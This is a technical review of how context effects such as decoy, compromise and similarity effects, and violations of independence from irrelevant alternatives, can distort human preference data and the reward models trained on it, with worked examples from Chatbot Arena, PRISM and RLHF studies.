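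Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in marketing journals. The attraction and compromise effects had the strongest support from realistic experiments, including some in shops and other natural settings. Realism was still low overall, mainly because participants' choices usually had no economic consequences. This is a serious weakness in research on shopping, but it matters less here because annotators don't pay for or live with the responses they choose either.

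*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations on the compromise effect and found that people chose middle options significantly more often than others. The effect was stronger when attributes were non-numeric and when there were more of them to trade off, both of which are typical of AI responses.

A popular middle option doesn't by itself break IIA, because many people may like moderate amounts of each attribute. The stricter test compares choices from a pair with choices from a set of three, and studies that used it tended to find a weaker effect. The meta-analysis also found that different ways of measuring extremeness aversion could lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens it.

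Most of these experiments test a decoy in one or two positions. Dumbalska and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, tested positions across the whole range of both attributes. Participants first guessed the monthly rent of 250 houses from photos. They then saw three houses at a time, each with a photo, an asking rent and a star rating based on their earlier guess, and ranked them by value for money. Each set included a cheap, modest house and an expensive, attractive one that offered similar value according to the participant's guesses. The third house could have any combination of ten quality levels and ten rent levels. The analysis covered 189 people, most of whom ranked more than 1,000 sets.

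Attraction and compromise both appeared clearly, but switching from a decoy for one main house to a decoy for the other shifted preferences between the two houses by only about 3 to 5 percentage points. Participants preferred the expensive house about 70% of the time, so a shift of 4 points changes the log odds by about 0.2. Simonson's 1989 estimate for products described by numbers implies a log-odds difference of more than 2 between opposing decoys.

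Adding a house that was better than one of the two main houses had the opposite effect and shifted preference toward the other main house. Annotators might behave similarly when one response is an improved version of X. They would rank the improved version first, but X might look worse beside it and rank below Y more often.

The similarity effect did not appear on average, possibly because of the ranking task. In the example of the train and the two buses, the red bus takes first choices from the blue bus but gives nobody a reason to change how they rank the train against the blue bus. In any random utility model, the chance of ranking one option above another does not depend on the other options in the set. This measure should therefore not detect a similarity effect caused only by substitution.

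By the same reasoning, the other two results are more serious. A random utility model can sometimes fit a compromise effect in first choices, but not a change in the order of the two main houses. Developers who collect rankings and split them into pairs train on this kind of order.

The three effects were also related across people. Participants with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect (correlation 0.72). The similarity effect correlated negatively with both attraction (−0.46) and compromise (−0.59). Dumbalska and colleagues reproduce this pattern with one mechanism, in which rival options push the perceived value of each attribute away from their own values. The average for a group of annotators may therefore hide large differences between them, and an annotator who is prone to the attraction effect is probably prone to the compromise effect too.

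Practice may not remove these effects. Liu and Trueblood asked online workers to choose between counting jobs, such as counting shapes in three pictures of 16 objects or two pictures of 24. In some blocks, the workers then had to do the job they chose, so they could learn what they liked. Context effects still appeared after this experience, but in the opposite direction from usual, even though the jobs were described with numbers. A further experiment with consumer goods and gambles suggested that the reversal was robust. The choice set may therefore still influence experienced annotators, in a direction that is hard to predict.

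### When does a worse option count as a decoy?

Rath and colleagues propose that many experiments failed to produce a decoy effect because their decoys were not asymmetrically dominated when people compared whole options. Researchers usually check dominance attribute by attribute instead. For a decoy to be asymmetrically dominated in Rath and colleagues' sense, people choosing between two options should nearly always prefer the target to the decoy but split about evenly between the competitor and the decoy.

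Counting pairwise wins shows why this could matter. Suppose the target and competitor tie, and the target beats the decoy. The target leads by one win to none if the competitor ties with the decoy, but they stay level at one win each if the competitor also beats it.

In earlier experiments, people picked the largest of three rectangles, and the results ranged from attraction to repulsion, depending partly on the layout. Rath and colleagues designed star-like shapes and asked people which one needed the least sand to fill it out into a square. In their preprint, when shapes were compared in pairs, people chose the target over the decoy more often than they chose the competitor over the decoy, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles. When three shapes were arranged in a triangle, the stars produced an attraction effect, while the rectangles produced no overall effect in either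 direction.

This could explain several of the earlier failures. Frederick and colleagues used a moldy orange as a decoy for a fresh one, with an apple as the competitor. Almost everyone would choose the apple over the moldy orange too, so being better than the moldy orange gives the fresh one no advantage over the apple. But the decoy effect can't strictly require an even split between competitor and decoy. In Frederick and colleagues' second gamble experiment, 79% of people who saw numbers preferred the competitor to the target, so at least as many would presumably have preferred it to the decoy. The decoy still raised the target's share from 21% to 37%. An even split may matter mainly when people judge options as wholes, as Rath and colleagues' participants did with shapes and as annotators probably do with text.

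### From short descriptions to AI responses

Frederick and colleagues ran two tests with written descriptions. In the first, 199 people chose between Italian restaurants. One had superb food but rude waiters and dirty tablecloths, and another had flawless service but only passable food. The decoy had less impressive food than the first and even worse service. The first restaurant's share was 49% with the decoy and 47% without it. An earlier study with similar descriptions had reported a rise from 38% to 61%, but it excluded the 18 people who chose the decoy, which could have distorted the comparison. The difference in the newer test has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the result is inconsistent with a rise as large as the earlier one but consistent with a smaller effect.

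The second test used orange juice. When people saw only a price and a quality score, the decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. When a verbal description accompanied the score, the share rose from 14% to 26%. When 517 new participants saw the descriptions without scores, the effect disappeared.

Frederick and colleagues asked half of these participants to turn the descriptions into scores from 0 to 100. This didn't bring the effect back, but it showed that people read the same words differently. The descriptions were meant to match scores of 70, 50 and 30, and only 10% of people came within 10 points of all three. If readers disagree this much about a one-line description of orange juice, they may also disagree about whether one long answer dominates another.

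When people rated the picture quality of televisions before choosing one, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When they rated it after choosing, the rise was smaller and not significant. A similar test with gambles found no attraction effect in either order. An annotation form that asks for separate accuracy and clarity scores before the overall choice might create some of the conditions for attraction, but the evidence is mixed.

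No participants in these experiments judged essays, summaries or AI responses. They could read how good each attribute was in the restaurant and juice descriptions, while an annotator has to work that out from the response, often from several hundred words. This should make dominance harder to notice, so attraction will probably be weak for most sets of independently written responses.

Dominance should be much easier to see when one response is a damaged copy of another, because the annotator only has to find the difference. But if X and Y are about equally good, a badly damaged copy of X will also lose to Y. According to Rath and colleagues, the best decoy has a flaw that is obvious beside X but too minor to decide the comparison with Y. The table applies this to the accurate answer X and the short answer Y. Its entries are predictions, not experimental results.

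| Added response | Is it clearly worse than X? | Does it also clearly lose to Y? | Likely attraction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X cut off halfway | Yes | Usually | Weak |
| X without its last example | Yes, side by side | Often not | Stronger |
| X with a paragraph repeated | Yes | Not for readers who value accuracy | Stronger |
| X with one wrong figure | Only if the annotator checks | Depends on the figure | Weak if few annotators notice |
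| A separate answer, slightly worse than X | Often unclear | Often not | Weak |

Developers can check for candidate decoys with ordinary pairwise comparisons. In the clearest case, annotators split evenly between X and Y and between Y and the added response, but nearly always prefer X to the added response. As with the inferior answer discussed earlier, Bradley–Terry scores cannot fit these three pairs.

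The compromise effect may depend less on careful reading, because annotators can see at a glance which of three responses is shortest and which is longest, and the middle one may look like a safe choice. Length is therefore a promising attribute for a first test with AI responses, if the test compares the same two responses with and without a third, extreme one.

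## How can a third response matter if annotators compare only two?

If annotators see only two responses at a time, there is no third response to influence their choice. IIA concerns how choices change from one choice set to another, so a direct test needs at least two sets that share a pair of options, which isolated pairs never provide.

Many preference pairs come from larger groups of responses. Annotators ranked the group, picked one response or rated them all, and developers then turned the results into pairs. Annotators who see only two responses at a time may still remember others from an earlier comparison.

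### How preference datasets present responses

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports rankings for 33,207 training prompts. With four to nine responses per prompt, these rankings yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Suppose one annotator ranks X first, Y second and an inferior response D third. Splitting this ranking into pairs produces three records (X beat Y, X beat D, and Y beat D), and the first doesn't show that the annotator also saw D.

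This loss is harmless if annotators rank as the Plackett–Luce model assumes. But if D changes the order of X and Y, as the third house did in the rent experiment by Dumbalska and colleagues, the label for X and Y depends on D, which the split has discarded.

Lambert describes a different problem with pairs from one ranking. They share a prompt and are highly correlated, so a reward model overfits if developers shuffle them into the dataset as though they were separate. The InstructGPT developers instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in one training batch and averaged their losses, so that a prompt with nine responses counts no more than one with four. This changes the weight of each prompt but not the labels.

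Annotators can also pick one response from several. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project on sentiment and summarisation, labelers picked from four samples by a single language model. The researchers agreed on only about 60% of these comparisons, partly because many of the samples were similar. Developers can fit each pick directly with the Plackett–Luce formula or split it into three pairs, with the winner beating each of the others, but both methods assume IIA.

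Even when annotators rate each response separately, they often do so with the other responses in view, which may affect the ratings. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations between people and language models. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which builds on these data, participants wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The model with the highest rating then answered the rest of the conversation, and at each later turn the participant rated two more of its responses. A pair from a later turn therefore contains two samples from one model, rated by someone who had already seen responses from other models.

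*UltraFeedback* (2023) used GPT-4 as an AI judge to rate four responses together on specific qualities and each response separately for overall quality. The developers suggest that joint rating lets the judge cross-check the responses and apply a consistent standard. Adding the joint ratings to other training data raised reward-model accuracy by 4.2 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for the separate ratings. But the joint ratings were also more detailed, which alone may explain the gap. Rating responses together could well both reduce random error and introduce context effects.

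The least visible way a third response can matter is that the labeler saw it in an earlier pair. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation data average about eight comparisons per post, but the counts don't show how often one labeler judged the same post repeatedly. A labeler who did may still have had an earlier summary in mind. In Simonson's battery experiment, a battery that nobody could choose still changed the choice between the other two, which suggests that a remembered summary could also affect a comparison.

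Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used PRISM's opening turns to test IIA directly. They treated the highest-rated response as the participant's choice and checked whether the odds of choosing an unrelated model over, say, Claude 2.0 changed when Claude 2.1 was also shown. For these two versions of Claude, the presence of one version multiplied the unrelated model's odds over the other by about 1.5 (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0), which is the similarity effect in real preference data. The evidence is narrow, however. The shift was smaller and not statistically significant when they included the only other pair of versions, and it was close to zero for different sizes of a model and for other models from the same lab.

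A random utility model with correlated tastes can explain the result for versions. Participants' ratings of two versions had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. If ratings had a joint normal distribution with these correlations, adding the sibling would shift the outsider's log odds by 0.20. Bakshi and colleagues observed a shift of 0.22 after excluding tied top ratings.

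### What Bradley–Terry implies for pairs alone

Some datasets do consist of isolated pairs. They can still test the Bradley–Terry model, which requires odds to multiply along a chain (the product rule):

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

According to Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), as long as the comparisons connect all the responses, a set of scores can reproduce every pairwise probability if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

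Suppose A is an answer in plain prose, and B and C are drafts of an answer in bullet points. B corrects a small mistake in C. When annotators see only one pair at a time, they prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating C should be the product of the first two odds, 1.22 and 3. That gives 3.67, or 79% of the time. If developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit is as follows.

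| Comparison | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 47% |
| B over C | 75% | 67% |
| A over C | 55% | 63% |

The fitted model's win rate for each pair is off by about 8 percentage points, and it scores B above A although most annotators prefer A to B. This happens because Bradley–Terry ranks responses by total wins when every pair is compared equally often. With 100 comparisons per pair, B wins 120 times and A wins 110.

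These numbers can arise without a decoy. For example, 55% of annotators might prefer prose and 45% bullet points, with three quarters of each group favoring the corrected draft over the other. Each annotator then has a fixed ranking of the three answers, as shown for population 1 in the next table. Population 2 has different rankings but produces identical pairwise percentages.

| Ranking, best to worst | Population 1 | Population 2 |
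|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 41.25% | 41.25% |
| A, C, B | 13.75% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 13.75% |
| B, C, A | 33.75% | 20% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 13.75% |
| C, B, A | 11.25% | 11.25% |

If offered all three answers, 55% of population 1 would choose A and 33.75% would choose B, so adding C raises the odds of A to B from 1.22 to 1.63. In population 2, 41.25% would choose A and 33.75% would choose B, so the odds stay at 1.22. A third population might be highly susceptible to decoys and still make the same choices in pairs. Even pairwise data that obey the product rule perfectly cannot rule out a decoy effect, because no annotator has seen three responses together.

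Xing suggests that uneven attention is another cause. Annotators may split evenly between two responses because the responses are equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small gap in quality. In Xing's model, the log odds equal the true gap multiplied by the attention the pair receives, plus any default preference, such as one for a familiar format. If attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales the scores. If it varies, the log odds around a loop of comparisons generally don't sum to zero. Xing constructs a case in which the majority is right about every pair but the fitted scores rank the second-best response first.

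To test whether real votes break the rule, Xing examined 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). The misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and less than half of that after a rough correction for noise. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, so the misfit may come from pooling rather than attention.

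*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in Arena votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Voters saw only two answers at a time, so no decoy on the screen could have caused the cycle. A single cycle is weak evidence even against Bradley–Terry, because a search through many groups of three models will find some cycles by chance. In Xing's data, no individual loop stood out after accounting for the number of loops, and the evidence came from the total across loops.

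### Related models in Chatbot Arena

Bakshi and colleagues looked for violations between near-copies, where choice theory predicts them. Two versions of a language model share most of their strengths and tendencies, so a voter comparing them has only a few differences to judge. A small improvement should therefore decide more votes than it would against an unrelated model, whose many other differences add noise. The bullet-point drafts in the example above behave this way.

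The test adds a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log odds of model i over model j = k × (score of i − score of j).

Bakshi and colleagues set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated one value of k for each kind of relationship, together with the scores. A value above 1 means votes are more one-sided than the score gap implies. If the noise in voters' judgments is normally distributed, with correlation ρ between related models and zero between unrelated ones, k is approximately 1/√(1 − ρ).

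The researchers assigned the relationships from public names and documentation before looking at any votes. This matters because a separate multiplier for every pair could fit almost any set of votes. The main dataset had 1.8 million votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties, and then pairs with fewer than 50 remaining votes, left 1.14 million. A second dataset, from 2025, covered newer models but had only a thirteenth as many votes.

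| Relationship | Model pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 (95% interval) | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. This multiplier implies a noise correlation of about 0.47. In one of the larger comparisons, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The 2025 estimates were jointly different from 1 (p = 0.004), but the individual estimates were much less certain because there were fewer votes.

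Chatbot Arena shows new models unusually often after their launch, frequently against their predecessors, so changes over time could have distorted the comparison. But when the researchers gave every model a separate score for each week, the multipliers barely changed. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The mix of prompts did not explain the effect either. Reweighting the votes to match the prompts given to unrelated models left the version multiplier at 1.37, and letting scores vary across 20 topics increased the 2025 multipliers.

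The treatment of ties makes more difference. The main analysis leaves out ties, which made up 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models, so it omits many votes in which the near-copies seemed equally good. Counting ties as half wins reduced the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. In a model that treats ties as a separate outcome, they were 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. The effect remains in both analyses, but its size for versions depends heavily on how ties are treated.

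If people struggle to tell near-copies apart, uneven attention should make votes between them less decisive, which is the opposite of what the data show. Differences between voters are a stronger alternative explanation. Some people may like the style of one lab's models while others dislike it. That disagreement affects votes between the lab's models and other models, but cancels out when two of the lab's own models are compared. The Arena data cannot distinguish this from individual voters focusing on the few differences between similar answers. Similar wording and formatting predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning. Wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data, but family relationships still added information in the 2024 answers.

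More flexible statistical models predicted new votes only slightly better than Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry with an allowance for ties had an average log loss of about 1.05 per vote. Adding six parameters for family relationships reduced this by 0.00096, or about 0.1%, on a random sample of held-out votes. Nearly all of the improvement came from predicting ties. Three rival statistical models, some with hundreds of parameters, had to learn from the votes alone which pairs to treat differently. They reduced the loss by at most 0.0002 and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models they had not seen.

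Log loss changes little when win rates are near 50%, so a small gain doesn't mean the plain scores gave the right odds. They put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even on the log scale, and the multipliers roughly halved this error. But the improvement may not carry over to new models. When the researchers applied the 2023–24 multipliers unchanged to the 2025 data, the gain in predicting winners was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

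The order of the leaderboard hardly changed either, since about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters most to a lab that wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new version's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other models were still off by about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes the lab collected.

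These results don't necessarily apply to reward models. Arena gives each language model one score across all prompts, while a reward model scores each response to a particular prompt. So Bakshi and colleagues also analysed the 2020 summarisation data, with 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 posts. The multiplier for two summaries from the same language model was 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24), relative to comparisons of a human summary with a model's. But the estimate fell to 1.02 in the training data alone, and choices between more similar summaries were less decisive, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call this test inconclusive. It remains unknown whether Bradley–Terry misjudges the gap between two samples from one model, a very common kind of pair in training.

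### What pairs cannot reveal about annotators

Isolated pairs also hide differences between annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show this with two equally large groups whose preferences are opposite and equally strong. If each annotator makes one anonymous pairwise choice, every comparison comes out at 50%, exactly as it would if every annotator were indifferent, and adding more annotators doesn't reveal the difference.

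Choices from three responses can distinguish the two cases. Suppose one group gives a short, a medium and a long answer scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the other group gives them 2, 1 and 0. Assume also that people within each group choose according to Plackett–Luce.

| Annotators | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that likes length | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Group that likes brevity | 67% | 24% | 9% |
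| Both groups together | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Indifferent annotators | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Annotators choose the medium answer less often when they are divided, because it is nobody's favorite. Stronger tastes would reduce its share further, so the three-way choices also show how divided the annotators are.

Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing econometrics theorem to show that one choice per person from three or more options can identify the full distribution of tastes. The theorem requires each person's score for a response to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. The features must vary enough across responses, the responses shown must not depend on who sees them, and each person must choose by the Plackett–Luce formula.

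The researchers tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases, and the method had to discover the groups and train a language model for each. For the two opposite personalities, the best of these models predicted 58% of choices when users had picked from three phrases. With pairs, it predicted 52% for one personality and 55% for the other. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% against 63%. Given the true groups and much more data, the method reached between 71% and 77% accuracy. Three options therefore helped with the opposite personalities, as theory predicts, but one choice per person still gave little information.

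*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for utilities with a joint normal distribution. If all responses have the same average utility, every pair splits evenly no matter how the utilities are correlated. Whatever the averages are, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise probabilities, which is why Bakshi and colleagues had to bring in outside information about which models were related. Annotators' picks of the best of three responses identify both the averages and the correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero and scale of the utilities. Full rankings also work, since they contain those picks.

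Pairs become more informative if developers record who judged them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that developers can recover a person's tastes from enough varied pairs, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is large for a realistic reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) aims only to estimate how much annotators vary in their preference between two responses. Most practical methods cannot do this from anonymous pairs, but two choices linked to the same person are enough. PRISM makes such links possible by attaching a pseudonymous identifier to each rating.

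Asking annotators to choose from three responses makes context effects possible, and the identification results assume that no annotator has them. In the example with the short, medium and long answers, suppose a compromise effect multiplies everyone's odds of choosing the medium answer over each of the others by about 1.54. Its share then rises from 24% to 33%, and the other two also get 33% each. The two opposed groups again look like annotators who don't care about length. This 9-point rise is only about half the average advantage that Simonson found for middle options.

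## What does a reward model learn when some responses are near-duplicates?

Language models often produce several near-copies of the same answer, particularly when developers sample repeatedly from one model. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes near-copies as a structural feature of generated text. The similarity effect is therefore probably the easiest of the three context effects to find in preference data.

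The problem near-duplicates cause depends on how annotators compare responses. When annotators pick a favorite from three or more responses, near-duplicates split the votes of the people who like them. When annotators compare pairs, near-duplicates don't split votes, but they change which other responses each response is compared with most often.

### How duplicates split the vote

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot guessing a person's favorite pet, where half of the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats. Adding "feline" to the possible answers "dog" and "cat" is like adding the red bus to a choice between the train and the blue bus, because it duplicates an existing option. "Dog" should still get half of the choices, but Plackett–Luce with equal scores gives each word a third.

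Xu and colleagues then work out what a reward model learns from such choices. They assume two types of response and two types of person. Each person likes all the responses of one type equally, likes none of the other type, and picks at random among the responses they like.

Suppose 60% of people prefer type 1, and every choice set contains two type 1 responses and one type 2 response. The majority splits evenly between its two favorites, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Plackett–Luce can match these shares exactly, with

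r(type 2) − r(type 1) = log(0.4 / 0.3) = log(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The reward model gives the higher score to the type that only 40% of people prefer. If annotators had seen one response of each type, the shares would have been 0.6 and 0.4, and type 1 would have scored higher by log(3/2), about 0.41.

In practice, the mix of responses varies from one choice set to the next. Let p be the share of people who prefer type 1, q the probability that a sampled response is type 1, and n the number of responses in each set. Only sets that contain both types affect the score gap. In those sets, the average proportion of type 1 responses is

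F = (q − qⁿ) / (1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ).

The denominator is the probability that a set contains both types. The numerator is the average proportion of type 1 responses over all sets, minus the part that comes from sets containing only type 1.

If the two types had equal scores, Plackett–Luce would predict that people choose type 1 from mixed sets with probability F. They actually choose it with probability p. When p < F, which is Xu and colleagues' failure condition, equal scores overpredict type 1, so the fitted score for type 2 must be higher.

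For pairs, F is always 0.5 because a mixed pair contains one response of each type, so any majority for type 1 is enough. For larger sets, F depends on how often the language model produces each type. The table assumes that 80% of sampled responses are type 1.

| Responses per choice set | F | Type 1's fitted score lead if 60% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.30 |
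| 9 | 0.77 | −0.87 |

A 60% majority wins with pairs, ties with sets of three responses and loses with sets of four. As the sets grow, F approaches 0.8, the proportion of type 1 responses among the samples. So when a language model already produces mostly the responses that most people want, it is harder for the reward model to learn that preference. Even when the majority is large enough to win, its lead is smaller than it would be with pairs. With a 70% majority, type 1 leads by 0.19 in sets of four, compared with 0.85 in pairs.

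Training then magnifies the error. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy from the first section would reduce the share of type 1 responses from 80% to about 17% with four responses per set, but raise it to more than 99% with pairs. Xu and colleagues prove a more extreme result, in which type 1 disappears altogether as the dataset grows, because their objective gives less and less relative weight to the penalty for leaving the starting model. They prove the same for DPO.

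Real responses are rarely perfect duplicates. If a perfect duplicate took half of the original response's votes, an unrelated response's odds over the original would double. For the two versions of Claude in PRISM, the corresponding factor is about 1.5.

### Picks, rankings and pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert choices from larger sets into pairs, which might be more robust. Whether this works depends on what annotators recorded. In the earlier example, there are two type 1 responses and one type 2 response, and 60% of people prefer type 1. If annotators only pick a favorite, each type 1 pick yields one win over type 2, while each type 2 pick yields two wins over type 1. Out of 100 annotators, 60 pick type 1 and 40 pick type 2, so type 1 gets 60 wins and type 2 gets 80. The odds are 4 to 3 in favor of type 2, as before.

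Full rankings avoid this problem. Anyone who prefers type 1 ranks both type 1 responses above the type 2 response, so type 1 wins 60% of the comparisons between the types. In the table, we assume that people randomly order responses they like equally.

| What annotators report | How developers fit it | Type 1's score lead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Bradley–Terry | 0.41 |
| Favorite of three | Plackett–Luce | −0.29 |
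| Favorite of three | Split into pairs | −0.29 |
| Ranking of three | Split into pairs | 0.41 |
| Ranking of three | Plackett–Luce | 0.69 |

Fitting the whole ranking with Plackett–Luce exaggerates the majority's preference here. When an annotator who prefers type 1 ranks one type 1 response first and the other second, the model counts the second choice as more evidence against type 2. If the set instead contained one type 1 response and two type 2 responses, type 1's lead would be only 0.20. Duplicates thus hurt their own type when annotators pick a favorite, but help it when developers fit full rankings.

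Splitting a ranking into pairs has a drawback too. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, notes that splitting discards the ranking's joint structure. In this example, that structure would show that people who like one type 1 response also like the other.

The problem remains relevant because researchers are still developing training methods based on Plackett–Luce. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends DPO to rankings of several responses and allows for uncertainty about how annotators rank a given list, which is a different problem from a list with too many copies of one answer.

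### The experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Their single prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give a short "no", while GPT-4 usually added a detail or two about Oppenheimer. The researchers sampled 100 responses from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

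GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. For each choice, the researchers asked it to pick the best response either for someone who wanted a concise answer (30% of the time) or for someone who wanted to learn more (70%). It picked a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, whether the GPT-3.5 response appeared with one GPT-4 response or three.

The researchers built two training sets of 800 choices each. Each choice in the first set was between one GPT-3.5 response and one GPT-4 response, while the second set offered three GPT-4 responses alongside the GPT-3.5 one. They trained a reward model on each set, tested both on 1,000 pairs, and averaged the results over three training runs.

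The reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted about 70% of the test choices and almost always gave the GPT-4 response the higher score. This is close to the best possible result, because about 30% of the choices favored GPT-3.5. The reward model trained on sets of four correctly predicted less than half of the test choices and tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher.

Vote splitting would produce this reversal. Three GPT-4 responses that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 response, so Plackett–Luce gives GPT-3.5 a lead of log(9/7), about 0.25. Xu and colleagues explain the result the same way, although one of their figures appears to be a slip. In their example, an annotator picks a concise response over an informative one with probability 2/5. They say that under IIA, going from one informative response to three would raise the probability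 of picking the concise response to 2/3, but constant odds would lower it to 2/11.

The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the error that the simple theory predicts, but not how often this happens in practice. It used one prompt, simulated choices and models from 2023, although Xu and colleagues report similar results for other prompts. The design also favored a reversed ranking, because with three GPT-4 responses for every GPT-3.5 response, GPT-4 needed more than 75% of the choices to get the higher score. An 80% majority would have produced the right order but much too small a score gap. Newer models wouldn't change this arithmetic, but real annotators might not treat three differently worded answers as interchangeable.

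### Why matching choice probabilities fails even with pairs

Some training methods aim for a language model that reflects the variety of people's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% another, the language model should produce them in those proportions. Xu and colleagues examine one such method, called inclusive learning. It uses the language model's own probabilities as the weights in the choice formula:

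P(a over b) = π(a) / (π(a) + π(b)).

Suppose there are 10 equally likely type 1 responses and m equally likely type 2 responses, and 60% of people prefer type 1. To match the pairwise choices, each type 1 response must be 1.5 times as probable as each type 2 response. The total probability of producing type 1 is then

10 × 1.5 / (10 × 1.5 + m) = 15 / (15 + m).

This gives the intended 60% when m is 10, but only 13% when m is 100 and 1.5% when m is 1,000. Preferences are the same in all three cases, but type 2 has more wordings, and each one adds to its total. The annotators saw only pairs, whereas the language model in effect chooses from every possible response at once, and the formula keeps the odds between any two responses the same in that much larger set.

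Xu and colleagues expect this to favor long answers. An idea that takes a thousand words can be worded in far more ways than one that takes ten, so it could dominate the output even if most people prefer the short one. A penalty for departing from the starting model helps, but they prove that, with enough data, type 1's share still shrinks toward zero as the number of type 2 responses grows. They prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the language model to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one by a fixed margin.

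Standard reward-model training on pairs avoids this problem. In the optimal policy formula, the score multiplies the starting model's probability for each response. If an idea has a hundred wordings, the starting model has already divided the idea's probability among them, so no single wording adds a full share.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes preference matching as a goal for alignment, which means preserving the ratios in people's preferences where possible. Xu and colleagues' example suggests applying such a goal to groups of equivalent responses, because if it is applied to individual wordings, the result depends on the number of wordings.

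### Near-copies in pairwise data

Near-copies can change a standard reward model's scores when annotators disagree, even if responses are compared in isolated pairs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by total wins, when every pair appears equally often. A response's rank therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

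*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses and three groups of annotators. Within each group, people choose according to Bradley–Terry. The table lists the exponential of each response's score, so a response with 100 beats one with 10 at odds of 10 to 1.

| Share of annotators | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
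| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

Across all annotators, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time and c beats a 55% of the time. We then add an exact copy of c. In the averages below, a response's comparison with itself counts as a tie.

| Response | Average win rate without the copy | Average win rate with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 53% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 53% |
| c | 47% | 48% |
| Copy of c | – | 48% |

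Adding the copy moves the top score from response a to response b, because the copy is another rival that b usually beats and a usually loses to. Without a penalty on large scores, a leads b by about 0.12 before the copy is added and trails by about 0.10 afterwards. Annotators' choices between a and b stay the same, so this is not a context effect in their behavior. The distortion comes from fitting one set of scores to groups with different preferences. If all annotators shared the same Bradley–Terry scores, those scores would fit every pair, and the number of copies in the dataset wouldn't matter.

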